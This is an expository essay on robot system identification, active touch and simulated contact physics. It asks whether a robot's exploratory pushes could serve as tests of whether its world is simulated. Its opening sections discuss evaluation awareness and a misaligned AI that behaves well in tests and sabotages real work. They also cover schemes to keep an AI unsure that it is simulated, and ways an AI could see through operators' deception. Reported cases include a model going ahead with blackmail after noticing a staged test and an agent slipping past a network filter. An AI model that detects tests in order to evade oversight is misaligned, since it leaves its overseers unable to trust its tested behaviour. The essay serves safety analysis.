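# System identification and active perception as cover for a robot's tests of reality

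## Why it matters whether a robot can test its world

A robot arm that has to lift a closed box will often push it first. In a warehouse, for example, the gripper might nudge a box, nudge it again a little harder, and then close on the sides and lift. An engineer watching the recording might ask what the two nudges were for. The usual, mundane answer is that the arm had no information about how heavy the box was or how easily it would slide, and a push is a simple way to find out. Roboticists call this system identification when the aim is to estimate the unknown quantities in a model of a physical system, and active perception when a robot chooses its movements in order to perceive better. Each nudge is an exploratory action, a movement that serves at least partly to gain information.

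The robot might also have pushed the box to find out whether the box is real. Engineers train and test many robots in computer simulations, where a box does not slide quite as a real one does, so a push that reveals the box's weight might also reveal whether the box is simulated. The push was a reality test if the robot chose it because it expected a different outcome in a simulated world than in a real one. On the recording, such a push may look exactly like one meant only to measure the box's weight.

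### Policies, simulators and the gap

A robot's policy is the program that determines what it does next. The policy, often a neural network, takes in camera images and joint angles and puts out motor commands many times a second. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one. In training, the robot tries the task repeatedly, a scoring rule rewards the attempts that go well, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network slightly after each batch of attempts. This can take a huge number of attempts, and the early ones go very badly. A real arm would wear out its gears, and probably damage some boxes, long before it learned to do the task well.

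A physics simulator is a program that stores the shapes, masses and friction of a robot and the things around it, and calculates in tiny time steps how they move and what happens when they touch. It can run many copies of the same robot at once. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes thousands of simulated robots pooling their experience to train a single walking policy within minutes, which engineers then put on a physical robot.

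Safety testers like simulators for much the same reasons. A robot arm can swing at a simulated person's head without hurting anyone, and the tester can replay a rare accident as often as she likes.

No simulator copies the world exactly. Simulated lighting is too clean, simulators reduce friction to a few numbers, and contact between hard surfaces is hard to calculate. Engineers call these differences in images, physics and behaviour the simulation-to-reality gap. They mostly treat it as a nuisance, because a policy that stacks simulated boxes well may fumble real ones. The gap also matters to safety testers, because a policy could in principle detect any difference large enough to make it fail, and so work out that it is in a simulation.

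### What a test loses when the robot can recognise it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. The best-known examples come from language models, which sometimes write the thought down. Early in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was asked about pizza toppings after being given hundreds of pages of essays in which someone had planted a sentence on the subject. It answered correctly and added that the sentence might be there to check whether it was paying attention. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* collects later cases, including one in which OpenAI's o3 was asked for an impossibly fast password program and concluded that the request was probably a trap. When researchers asked models directly whether a scenario was real or staged, they were right about 75% of the time. Nadeau expected models to outperform savvy humans soon.

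This is awkward for testers, and a simple calculation shows how awkward. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real jobs only if it passes every one. Before testing, the company thinks the AI is equally likely to be aligned (it aims to do the job properly) or misaligned (it would rather sabotage the work once in use). Suppose a misaligned AI sabotages 1% of its tasks at random. Its chance of passing every test is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is very strong evidence that the AI is aligned.

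If the misaligned AI can recognise tests, it behaves well on all 1,000 of them and sabotages all 10,000 jobs. An aligned AI would have produced the same clean test record, so the odds that the company's AI is aligned are still even after testing.

This argument does not require a machine to have a mind. In 2015 investigators found that some Volkswagen diesels carried software that recognised an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a simulated robotic hand that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object, but learned to appear to the raters as though it had grasped it.

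A model that notices a test does not always behave better, however. Nadeau mentions an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 remarked on how artificial the situation was and went ahead with blackmail anyway. Once a model can tell a simulator from a real warehouse floor, its good behaviour in the simulator is no longer a safe guide to its behaviour on the floor, whether it behaves better or worse when it notices a test.

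### The proposal to keep an AI uncertain

One response is to make sure the AI cannot tell tests from real jobs. In the coding example, it would then have to sabotage both at the same rate, *p*. If the testers catch every act of sabotage they see, the AI survives testing with probability (1 − *p*)^1000 and can expect 10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^1000 successful acts in all. That expression peaks at a little under four, when *p* is about one in a thousand, whereas an AI that recognised the tests could manage 10,000.

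So the benefit is real even with an AI whose goals are thoroughly bad, but it comes with conditions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that the AI must also forget whether it has already acted in a simulation, since an agent that remembers passing its tests can work out that they are over. Another version keeps the AI uninformed from the start. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposed testing small societies of AIs in sealed simulations. According to Bayesian Investor's *review love in a simbox* (2022), the AIs would have little chance of detecting the simulation and little evidence about what sort of world might be running it.

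The most ambitious form of the proposal reaches past testing altogether. If an AI can never rule out that it is in a simulation, it may go on behaving well in the real world, even after it has become powerful enough to do as it pleases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this in his 2014 book on superintelligence and called it anthropic capture. His reasoning comes down to a comparison. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the AI gives to being in a simulation, *r* for what it expects its simulators to pay for cooperation, and *g* for what it would gain by rebelling if the world is real. It cooperates when

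*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *g*.

At a *p* of 10%, the simulators' reward has to be worth more than nine times the gain from rebellion. Bostrom was thinking of AIs with modest goals, for which that gain is small. An AI that wants a fixed handful of reward tokens has little to gain from conquering a planet, so *g* is small and even a slight suspicion that it is in a simulation might hold it back. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could gain enormously in a real universe and would have little influence inside a simulation, so it would act as if the world were real even if it thought that unlikely.

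An AI could reasonably doubt whether its world is real, even though people tend to dismiss the idea that they themselves might be simulated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that we know perfect simulations are possible for at least some artificial agents, because some are simple enough for us to build such simulations. Such an agent could have a fairly complete picture of the world, know that people run simulations of agents like itself, and still be unsure whether it was in one.

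Habdank, a current proponent, argues from behaviour. In stress tests of 16 models, he notes, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. All the situations were staged, and only the model's judgement of them varied. In separate experiments on scheming, awareness of being tested causally reduced covert actions. If the belief drives the behaviour, an AI that always believed it was observed would never think it could defect unobserved. Habdank doubts that belief in an observer is enough, so he would add a purpose (the simulation exists for humanity) and a stake (the AI ends when the simulation does). He offers all this as a hypothesis to test.

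*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) describes a stranger variant, in which humans would commit now to asking a future benevolent AI, if they ever build one, to simulate every potentially hostile AI, perhaps trillions of times. A hostile AI that arrived earlier could then never be sure that it was the original.

Even supporters of the idea have reason to be careful with it. A liar can threaten an AI that takes its possible simulators seriously. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the term "anthropic capture" for a case in which a hostile AI tells a second AI that it will simulate millions of copies of it in its present situation and punish those that disobey. The belief also has to last. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, requires any weakness that designers plant in an AI's reasoning to persist over time, and an AI has little reason to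 keep believing in simulators who never intervene.

### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the whole approach is hopeless against a superintelligence. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to a plan they have repeatedly heard from AI researchers, which is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat until it no longer trusts any apparent escape. They answer that today's models already recognize many tests as tests, and that a far cleverer AI would have much better evidence to go on.

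Some of that evidence comes from the world's size. The real world is big enough to contain an explanation of how the AI came to exist, and it has vastly more computing power than the AI needs. Some of the evidence comes from history. Suppose the AI makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, and human-level minds make a billion trades over the next day. The operators could easily fake a billion dumb trades, but it would be harder to fake how a market of intelligent people responds to a superintelligent move. The laws of physics are also simple enough to look like a world in their own right, whereas a video game looks like a game with an AI added to it.

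Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI might wonder whether the real universe is itself somebody's simulation. But they see no reason for it to suppose that the simulators care what happens to humans. Without that belief, the AI has no reason to include the simulators' reward in Bostrom's comparison.

Soares has separately considered how operators might deceive an AI that tests its world. They could in principle intercept each check and plant a false result, or a false memory of having made the check. But the AI can make its later actions depend on the results. If it tests how much computing power is available by factoring a very large number, for example, it can use the factors later, and made-up ones will cause failures in places the operators never thought to cover. The operators would have to keep the deception consistent across everything the AI thinks and does, while the AI grows more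 capable and, by design, already knows that they tamper with its mind. Soares suspects that anyone who understood an AI well enough to do this could build one that did not need deceiving.

These objections look strong when applied to a superintelligence with free access to the real world, but they are much weaker for a warehouse arm. The arm's policy may contain no information about stock markets or its own origins, and the arm has no way to investigate them. Convincingly faking everything such a robot can sense would take much less work than faking the whole world.

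Hardly any of the argument is about touch, either. It concerns the world's size, computing power and history, which an AI would learn about by looking far beyond its own reach. Soares does suggest that an AI could measure the computing power around it with physical experiments, on fluids for instance, but their purpose is to reveal how large the world is. His remark that invented environments are full of odd tics and arbitrary choices is more relevant to touch, because those are faults in the local rules, which a robot can test by handling objects. By pushing a box, for example, it might find that friction matches a formula suspiciously well.

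If so, contact could undo the uncertainty in a robot that knows almost nothing about the wider world. A useful result would shift *p*, which would shift the balance between cooperating and rebelling. The people running the robot would then want to know that it had been checking, so they need a monitor, a person or program that reads the robot's record and judges what it is doing.

Monitors already have trouble with plainer cases. Habdank describes one from 2026 in which an AI agent in a monitored training environment got through a gap in the network filter and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, but the run continued for hours, and a later review found similar cases that the system had not flagged at the expected severity. Unlike that agent, a robot arm that nudges a box before lifting it has broken no rule, and it may well be doing its job.

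Does a reality test differ in principle from the pushes and trial lifts that the robot's work already requires? If it does, can a monitor detect the difference from the records it is likely to have?

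## How robots measure mass, friction and pose by acting

Roboticists have spent decades working out how a robot should push, lift and touch things to learn about them. They have several overlapping names for this, but the differences between them matter to anyone judging what a particular push was for.

In system identification, the robot applies known forces, records what happens, and searches for the values of mass, friction and other parameters that make its model fit the recording. The robot's reason for moving doesn't matter, so data from ordinary work will do if the movements were informative.

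Whether a robot's perception is active depends on why the robot acts. The computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy introduced the term "active perception" in 1988 for the deliberate control of how a machine gathers its data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Active Visual Perception*, give the example of a mobile robot that receives a stream of new images as it follows a route. This is not active perception, because the images are a by-product of driving. It would be active perception if the robot took the same route in order to see behind an obstacle.

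In interactive perception, a robot also applies force to objects. It can't learn a closed box's weight by circling it with a camera, because weight, roughness and softness only show up on contact. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) describes an old experiment in which the psychologist James Gibson asked people to find a reference object among a set of odd-shaped ones. They were 49% accurate with a single picture, 72% when they watched the objects rotate, and 99% when they could pick them up and turn them. A robot that handles objects itself also has a record of the force it applied, so it can compare the response with its model's prediction.

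When a robot nudges an object before lifting it, the nudge can be all of these things at once. Whether it counts as active perception depends only on why the robot made it.

### Weighing a box

The simplest way to find the mass of a box is to lift it and hold it still. The upward force then equals the weight, *F* = *mg*, where *m* is the mass and *g* is 9.81 m/s². For a 1 kg box that is 9.81 N. Suppose the force sensor's readings scatter by about 0.5 N. A single reading then gives the mass to within about 50 g. The average of 25 independent readings scatters a fifth as much, by 0.1 N, which leaves an error of about 10 g. (Averaging does nothing about a sensor that always reads slightly high.)

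The robot may be unable to lift the box, though, or its operators may forbid lifting until it knows the weight, so it pushes the box instead. In a slow, steady push across the floor, the only resistance is friction, and the force is *F* = *μmg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *m* is the mass. If the box has a mass of 1 kg and *μ* is 0.4, the sensor reads 3.92 N. It would read the same for a 2 kg box on a floor where *μ* is 0.2. Repeating the push can improve the robot's estimate of *μ* times *m*, but it can't determine either value separately.

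The robot can separate mass from friction by lifting the box to get *m* and then dividing to get *μ*, or by pushing the box at two different accelerations. Accelerating the box takes extra force in proportion to its mass but doesn't change the friction, so *F* = *μmg* + *ma*. At 1 m/s² the robot needs 4.92 N and at 3 m/s² it needs 6.92 N. The extra 2 N produces an extra 2 m/s², so the mass is 1 kg and the rest of the force is friction. With the same sensor, 25 readings at each acceleration and perfectly measured accelerations, the error in the mass is about 71 g, seven times the error from lifting.

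Early pushing systems mostly avoided the problem by making assumptions. *Estimation and Exploitation of Objects' Inertial Parameters in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation* (Mavrakis and Stolkin, 2019) describes one in which the robot slowly increased its pushing force until a symmetrical object began to slide, then calculated the mass from that force. The method was very accurate, but the researchers had to supply the friction coefficient. The survey also covers an analysis of objects of known shape in contact with a hard surface. If a robot can track such an object's motion but cannot measure the contact forces, it can in principle find only the ratio of the object's mass to its rotational inertia (its resistance to being spun). If the robot can also measure the forces, it can find both quantities.

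A robot can sometimes do better by estimating relative masses instead of absolute ones. In *Estimating Mass Distribution of Articulated Objects using Non-prehensile Manipulation* (Kumar, Ha and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm pushed hinged chains across a surface of unknown friction to estimate only how the mass was distributed among the links. Friction on each link is proportional to its mass, so the friction coefficient *μ* cancels out of the ratios.

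In practice, confusing mass with friction causes the mistakes that the formula predicts. *Nudge Before You Push* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a four-legged robot that has an arm and meets boxes on its patrol route. Under the site's rules, the robot may push boxes of up to 3 kg out of the way, but only people may move heavier ones. The robot nudges a box for a couple of seconds, and in simulation a neural network estimated its mass from the force readings.

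Li and colleagues also calculated that an ideal estimator, given each box's exact resistance but not its friction, would have an average error of 0.64 kg on simulated boxes of 0.5 to 15 kg. Their network, using touch and camera data from two nudges, had an average error of 0.65 kg, so a better touch sensor would have helped very little on those boxes. A second nudge on an adjacent side of the box cut the error from 0.72 to 0.64 kg in a matched comparison and improved the robot's estimate of where the weight sat from side to side. A second nudge on the same side as the first did not improve that estimate.

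On real floors, a test cube's apparent friction was 0.61 on carpet and 0.47 on a plastic sheet. The robot then used a simple force threshold to judge two identical-looking boxes weighing 1.47 and 5.30 kg, and was right 15 times out of 20. It wrongly approved the heavy box twice, both times on the slippery plastic, and wrongly rejected the light box three times, always on carpet.

### Finding a box by touch

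A robot also needs to know an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Cameras often measure this well enough, but they do badly when the gripper blocks the view. The robot can then estimate the pose by touch.

The pose of a rectangular box of known size lying flat on a table has three unknowns, two for position and one for rotation. Each touch of the robot's finger shows that some part of the box's surface is at that spot. Two touches along one side give its direction, and a third on an adjacent side fixes the box's position, as long as the robot has correctly identified the sides.

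Spacing the touches farther apart lets the robot measure the object's angle more accurately without extra touches. If each touch is accurate to 1 mm and the first two are 2 cm apart, the robot's estimate of the angle will be off by roughly 4 degrees. If they are 20 cm apart, the error falls to 0.4 degrees.

*Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation* (2025) compares two standard ways for a robot to choose its next touch. The robot can keep a full set of beliefs about where the object might be and choose the touch it expects to narrow them most, with the expected narrowing measured by mutual information. Or it can work from its single best guess and choose the touch whose result would be most sensitive to an error in that guess. The second method needs less computation, but on its own it ignores what earlier touches have established, so the robot may keep returning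 to the same informative corner.

Touching a light object tends to move it, but according to Bohg and colleagues, research on active touch often assumes that the object stays still.

### Why some movements inform more than others

Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, is an exact measure of the sensitivity that guides the choice of a touch. If a reading depends on an unknown quantity and carries bell-shaped random noise of fixed size *σ*, the Fisher information in that reading is *s*²/*σ*², where *s* is the change in the expected reading per unit change in the unknown. The information from independent readings adds up. A movement is informative if changing the unknown would noticeably change what the robot feels.

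Under the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased method of estimation can have a variance (the square of the typical error) smaller than one divided by the Fisher information. In the static lift, each extra kilogram adds 9.81 N, so *s* is 9.81 and the Fisher information from 25 readings is 25 × (9.81/0.5)², or about 9,600. The smallest possible typical error is one over the square root of that, or 0.010 kg. Averaging the readings already reached 10 g, so no other unbiased method could have been more precise with the same readings.

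With several unknowns the information becomes a table, or matrix, with an entry for each pair. The slow push shows why the pairs matter. Each reading carries about 62 units of information about the mass if the robot already has the friction. If it does not, the robot has to subtract whatever a change in friction could have imitated:

information left about *m* = *I*(*m*,*m*) − *I*(*m*,*μ*)² / *I*(*μ*,*μ*).

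The slow push gives no information about mass separate from friction, because a change in friction can affect the readings in exactly the same way as a change in mass. Using two accelerations makes the effects partly distinguishable. The 50 readings would carry about 7,200 units of information about the mass if friction were known, but only 200 remain after subtracting what a change in friction could explain. The error is one over the square root of 200, or 0.071 kg, the same 71 g as before. Doubling the difference between the two accelerations would halve that error, so a robot has a sound, ordinary reason to push harder than the job requires, up to the point where the box tips over.

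Statisticians worked out this kind of experiment design long ago. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) applied it to robot arms that learn in simulation. It starts from the observation that a robot can often explore competently before it can do its task. For example, hitting a ball to a particular spot requires an estimate of the ball's mass, but the arm can get that estimate by hitting the ball almost anywhere.

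ASID first trains an exploration policy in a simulator. The policy earns a high score for movements that minimize the sum of the Cramér-Rao bounds over all the unknowns. Statisticians call this an A-optimal design. The most informative movement depends on the true mass and friction, which the robot is still trying to find, so ASID averages the score over a range of plausible values. It also has no formula for the sensitivities, so it estimates them by changing each unknown slightly in the simulator and recording how much the outcome changes.

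The robot then runs the exploration policy in the real world for one episode. A search program adjusts the simulator until its version of the episode matches the real one. Finally, a new policy learns the task in the corrected simulator and is then used directly on the robot.

In simulated tests, a rod that the arm had to balance tilted by an average of 4 to 15 degrees after random exploration, depending on where its weight was, and by less than one degree with ASID. When the arm had to hit a golf ball to a target on a surface of unknown friction, ASID succeeded 28% of the time and random exploration about 11%. In another test, the ground had patches of grass, sand and gravel, each with its own friction. ASID's policy learned to hit the ball into every patch, while the method of Kumar and colleagues, which rewards pushes that improve a second network's estimates, mostly left the ball near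 where it started.

Memmel and colleagues then tested ASID on a real arm against domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulated worlds with different masses and friction in the hope that it will work in the real one. ASID balanced the rod in 6 of 9 attempts and domain randomisation in none. Three of the attempts used a rod whose weight was near the middle, and ASID succeeded in only one of those because its measurements left the mass distribution ambiguous. In the other task, a small version of shuffleboard, the arm slides a puck into a zone on a waxed board, and each shot shifts the wax. ASID landed 7 of 10 shots and domain randomisation landed 3 of 10.

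The rod result is hard to explain by chance. The shuffleboard result is weaker. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good methods would show a gap that large about 18% of the time. Neither real-world experiment compared the designed exploration with a simpler way of collecting data, so the evidence for the design itself came from simulation.

The next year, in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the method to walking robots, where the unknowns are mostly in the robot's own body. They were wary of training a legged robot to explore from scratch because it might thrash about, so their system, SPI-Active, keeps a working walking policy and searches only for the sequence of commands (speeds, turns, gaits) that would yield the most Fisher information. They tested it on a four-legged robot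 carrying 4.7 kg, around a third of its own weight.

Compared with a policy trained on the manufacturer's figures plus the payload, SPI-Active cut errors by 52% in a forward jump, 63% in a turning jump, 42% in following speed commands and 27% in holding a commanded tilt. An earlier stage, which used only hand-designed movements, had cut the same errors by 40%, 36%, 20% and 4%. The exploratory commands made the robot move faster than usual and leap off all four feet at once more often, which an onlooker would probably have noticed.

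A movement can, however, add information about two properties and still leave them hard to tell apart. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, give the example of a weight that moves against a damper, a device that resists motion more at higher speeds. Moving the weight energetically adds information about both the mass and the damping. But an estimate with too high a mass and too low a damping still reproduces nearly the same motion, and the score that ASID and SPI-Active use can keep improving while the two remain hard to separate. A better movement would alternate between phases where acceleration dominates and phases where speed does.

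The method scores each unknown by the share of its information that remains after the subtraction, and splits a ten-second movement into five parts to let each specialise. On a simulated four-legged robot with 50 unknowns, the average error was 7.3% of the range searched, compared with 10.3% for SPI-Active and 11.2% for ordinary walking commands. On a simulated quadrotor, an older design criterion performed better than the method.

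A robot rarely needs all 50 numbers equally. *Learning What Matters* (2026) compares 26 robots and finds that the information can be concentrated in a few critical quantities, which is a reason to focus exploration on them. All these methods refine estimates within one model of the world, while related methods choose actions that help distinguish between competing models.

### Where the measuring happens

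In ASID and SPI-Active, the robot first explores to improve its model, then uses that model to do the task. Industrial arms do something similar when they perform a prescribed set of movements to identify a new load. This arrangement is the easiest for an outsider to follow because the exploratory movements happen at a separate time and usually run from a separate program.

In other systems, robots take measurements while doing the task. *Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026) describes two arms that press on a box from either side and raise it slowly. As they lift, one program estimates the box's mass and centre of mass from the contact forces, and another works out how hard each arm must press to stop the box slipping without crushing it. The lifting path comes from a demonstration or an earlier plan. Because the robot makes no movement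 specifically to gain information, the lift is not an exploratory action by the definition used here.

A lift becomes a test as soon as the robot adjusts it to learn more. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this situation around 1960 and called it dual control. Every command a controller sends moves the machine and also changes how much the controller will learn from the response. If an arm carrying a box of unknown mass across a room starts a little more sharply than it needs to, it gets a better estimate of the mass early on and can take the first corner faster. An ideal dual controller would weigh the drawbacks of the sharp start against the time saved at the corner and choose the best movement overall.

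The only way to divide that movement into a working part and a measuring part is then to calculate what the arm would have done if learning had no value. The ideal also takes far too much computation for most real machines, because the controller would have to consider every reading it might get and how each would change its later choices. Engineers therefore approximate it, often by running the best available controller for the task and adding a small test signal to its commands. The test signal, at least, is separate from the task commands and can be looked for. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) analyses a setup of this kind for a simple class of systems and shows that the formula for the Fisher information becomes simpler when the exploring controller is also the best one for the task.

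Mavrakis and Stolkin mention a neater arrangement in which a robot and a person carried an object together. The robot could make some movements without disturbing the person's handling of the object, and it used those movements to identify the load.

Rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, estimates the effects of friction and payload as the robot walks, without an explicit measuring step. Engineers train a walking policy in a simulator, where they know the exact friction and payload and can give the policy these values in compressed form. A second network learns to estimate the compressed values from the last fraction of a second of joint readings and commands. The true values are unavailable on the real robot, so the policy uses the second network's estimates, which change within moments when the ground turns slippery.

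The robot has in effect identified its surroundings, but its memory may hold no number that an engineer could read as "friction". It is harder to say whether the robot also explores. Training rewards good walking, so it could reinforce a slightly odd first step if that step improved the robot's guesses and made later steps safer. No engineer would have asked for that step or recorded its purpose.

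### Does the robot need to explore?

A robot's operators cannot use the evidence to classify every exploratory movement as either necessary or suspicious, but the evidence does show when a robot can manage without exploring.

A robot can sometimes estimate an object's mass just by looking. If it can see the object's shape, and the density is known and even, it can calculate the mass from the volume. Mavrakis and Stolkin consider this reasonable for objects such as logs, rocks and metal components. For living things, researchers have fitted formulas that link size to weight, and these work for fish, citrus fruit and pigs. One group trained a network on pictures and weights of products from Amazon's website, and it estimated the weight of household objects almost as well as people do. None of these methods works for a closed box, because the contents could be pillows or books.

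In the nudging experiments, Li and colleagues gave simulated boxes masses unrelated to their size or appearance, so no policy could learn to judge mass by looking. Across 300 simulated patrol layouts, a policy that judged boxes by appearance approved 55.5% of those above the 3 kg limit. The figure would probably be lower in a real warehouse, where bigger boxes tend to be heavier. When the robot nudged the boxes and watched them with a camera, it approved 4.3% of the heavy ones, and 2.9% when it also used touch. The robot still had to push the boxes, but most of what the push revealed was visible to the camera.

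The robot can also use weights that are already known. The warehouse that packed the boxes may well have their weights on file, and the robot can remember the weight of any box it has already measured. When the patrol robot reused its earlier measurements, it made about 5.9 nudges per layout, compared with 8.5 when it rechecked every box, and its routes and error rate were just as good. Reusing measurements this way depends on noticing when someone has swapped a box. When the robot missed every swap, the share of heavy boxes it approved rose from 3.3% to 16.9%.

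Records help less with friction, because it depends on both the box and the floor and can change when the box reaches a strip of carpet. They still make any remaining measurement much easier. In the two-acceleration push, a robot that already knew the friction would find the mass to within 12 g instead of 71 g from the same readings.

A robot does not need to know a quantity if some action works for every value the quantity could plausibly have. A cautious robot can grip a box hard enough for the heaviest likely load, if the box can withstand the force. The patrol robot could detour around every box without breaking any rule about heavy ones. In sensorless manipulation, a machine tilts a tray in a planned sequence so that a part slides against the walls and ends up facing the right way, however it started. Bohg and colleagues note that this requires no sensor feedback.

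A cautious policy fails when different physical values call for different actions. The rod in the ASID experiment has to rest on its balance point. A policy that cannot find out where the weight is has no safe compromise, which is presumably why domain randomisation scored 0 out of 9. Even where a compromise exists, it can work poorly. Sobanbabu and colleagues also tried training the walking robot across a much wider range of simulated bodies. Errors in the forward jump were 75% higher than with the ordinary training range, although the robot was 15% better at holding a tilt.

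In the patrol simulation, a robot that gave each new box one nudge travelled 6.1% less than one that always detoured, and it called for human help 0.12 times per patrol instead of 0.26. These improvements were useful but modest, since the always-detouring robot still did its job. A robot that tried to shove everything did nearly as well on distance, travelling 5.6% less than the detouring robot. Nudging was worthwhile mainly because of the site's rule about heavy boxes, which the shoving robot constantly broke.

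Li and colleagues give their robot a rule for deciding whether a nudge is worth the trouble. It nudges a new box only if

Nudging a box to find out whether it is light enough to push saves a patrolling robot time, on average, when (chance that the box is light) × (time saved by pushing instead of detouring) × (number of patrols that will benefit) > (time the nudge takes).

In their simulation, a nudge takes about 7.4 seconds. Suppose half the boxes are light enough to push aside, and moving one saves ten seconds per patrol. If a box is likely to stay for three more patrols, the expected saving is 15 seconds, so the nudge is worth the time. On the final patrol, the expected saving is five seconds, which is less than the nudge takes. An engineer can use rules like this to check whether a particular nudge made sense for the job, at least when the robot's estimates are recorded.

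A robot may need to measure without needing specially designed movements to do so, and the case for such movements is weaker than the ASID results might suggest. *Active Visual Perception* warns that success at a task does not by itself show that choosing the observations helped, and asks researchers to compare against simpler strategies.

Shin and colleagues compared ordinary walking commands with commands designed for system identification on a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained with the uncorrected simulator fell in 22.35% of trials. System identification from ordinary walking commands reduced this to 2.59%, compared with 1.81% for SPI-Active's designed commands and 0.71% for Shin and colleagues' own. Ordinary walking was therefore enough to achieve more than nine-tenths of the improvement.

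They also tested a real humanoid, estimating 60 motor and joint parameters and then predicting movements they had not used for the estimates. Ordinary commands cut the prediction error by 11.9%, SPI-Active by 10.0% and their own method by 14.4%. They concede that the improvement in the humanoid's actual control was limited. But designed commands did beat randomly chosen ones in SPI-Active's own jumping tests on real hardware, so the design may well matter for demanding movements.

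A robot often does not need an elaborate test to measure the mass of a box in a warehouse. A plain lift with an ordinary sensor gives the mass to within about 10 g, and an arm that is going to lift the box anyway gets that measurement without any extra movement. If the arm first pushes the box in some elaborate way, its operators can reasonably ask what the push was expected to reveal that the lift would not. There may be a good answer, such as the friction or a rule against lifting heavy loads, but it is not enough to say that robots have to explore.

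## What makes an action a test of reality

An action is a reality test if the robot chose it because it expected the outcome to differ between a simulated world and a real one. Pushing an object slowly, dropping a cup or tapping a table with a finger might therefore be a reality test on one occasion and ordinary work on another.

Under this definition, whether a push is a reality test depends on what the robot would have done if it had expected the same outcome in both worlds. If it would have pushed the box anyway, with the same force and at the same angle, the push was not a reality test, however much it revealed. If it would have skipped the push or made it differently, the expected difference in outcomes affected its choice, and the push counts as a reality test even if it also helped to weigh the box.

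A robot can therefore find out that it is in a simulation without testing for it. Suppose an arm lifts a cup to clear a table, and the robot notices that the cup trembles in the gripper in a way that no real cup does. The trembling is evidence of a simulation, but the robot lifted the cup only to do its job. A trained policy may even encode the difference between simulated and real objects without making any movement in order to detect it. Preventing every reality test would therefore not keep a robot from getting this kind of evidence.

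Estimating a quantity is also different from testing reality. A robot that pushes a box to find the friction coefficient has already accepted a model of friction and only needs the coefficient's value, which is useful whether the world is real or simulated. In a reality test, the robot compares a model of the real world with a model of a simulation and judges which better explains its readings.

Fault detection also involves two competing explanations, but they concern the robot's own equipment. An arm might close its gripper on empty air to check that the force sensor reads zero. The result doesn't settle whether the arm is in a simulation, because engineers can simulate a broken sensor and a real sensor may work perfectly. A robot could still mistake a simulator error for an equipment fault, or the reverse. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports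 that some simulated objects stayed stuck to a gripper after it had opened. A robot could reasonably attribute that error to glue on the gripper.

### How simulated contact departs from real contact

When a box rests on a real floor, the floor can push it up but can't pull it down, and the push disappears once the box leaves the floor. Friction can't exceed a fixed multiple of that upward push. While the box slides, friction acts directly against the motion. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) treats these three rules as the standard physics of rigid contact. The rules are hard to solve together because they switch abruptly between cases, such as sticking and sliding, so most simulators solve an easier version.

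One simulation shortcut replaces the round limit on friction with a four-sided pyramid. On a uniform real floor, friction is the same whichever way a box slides. The pyramid pulls the friction force towards its corners, so a box sliding diagonally can meet up to 41% more friction than one sliding along one of the pyramid's axes. Adding more sides reduces the error but requires more computation.

MuJoCo, a simulator popular in machine-learning research, keeps the round limit but relaxes a different rule, so a contact force can act on sliding objects that float slightly above the floor. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, the gap equals the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With 2-millisecond steps, a coefficient of 0.4 and a speed of 0.1 m/s, the gap is 0.08 mm, which is probably too small for a robot arm to detect. Roboticists still disagree about whether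 this matters. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, count the gliding among the unphysical shortcuts that a simulator should avoid, but they are also promoting their own simulator, which avoids it.

Both shortcuts start from an idealised law of friction, which leaves out the worn patches and dust on real floors. *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation* (2018) pointed out that most simulators at the time used a single coefficient and assumed that friction is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together.

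Some artefacts are much cruder than this. Zhou and colleagues recorded a simulated robot placing a can in a basket and letting go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it, and it flew out of the basket. The physics engine, NVIDIA's PhysX, had calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres when the two were not touching, and it pushed them apart in one step. When the researchers set the can down in the basket in 300 slightly different poses, with no robot present, PhysX threw it out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%.

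Tests against real objects show which kinds of contact a simulator gets right. For *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) filmed real objects sliding, bouncing and bending, with 20 trials of each task, and rebuilt 14 of the tasks in three physics engines. They set friction, mass and stiffness to their measured values and left the other settings alone. They then measured how far each simulated path was from the average real path, in units of the typical scatter between real trials.

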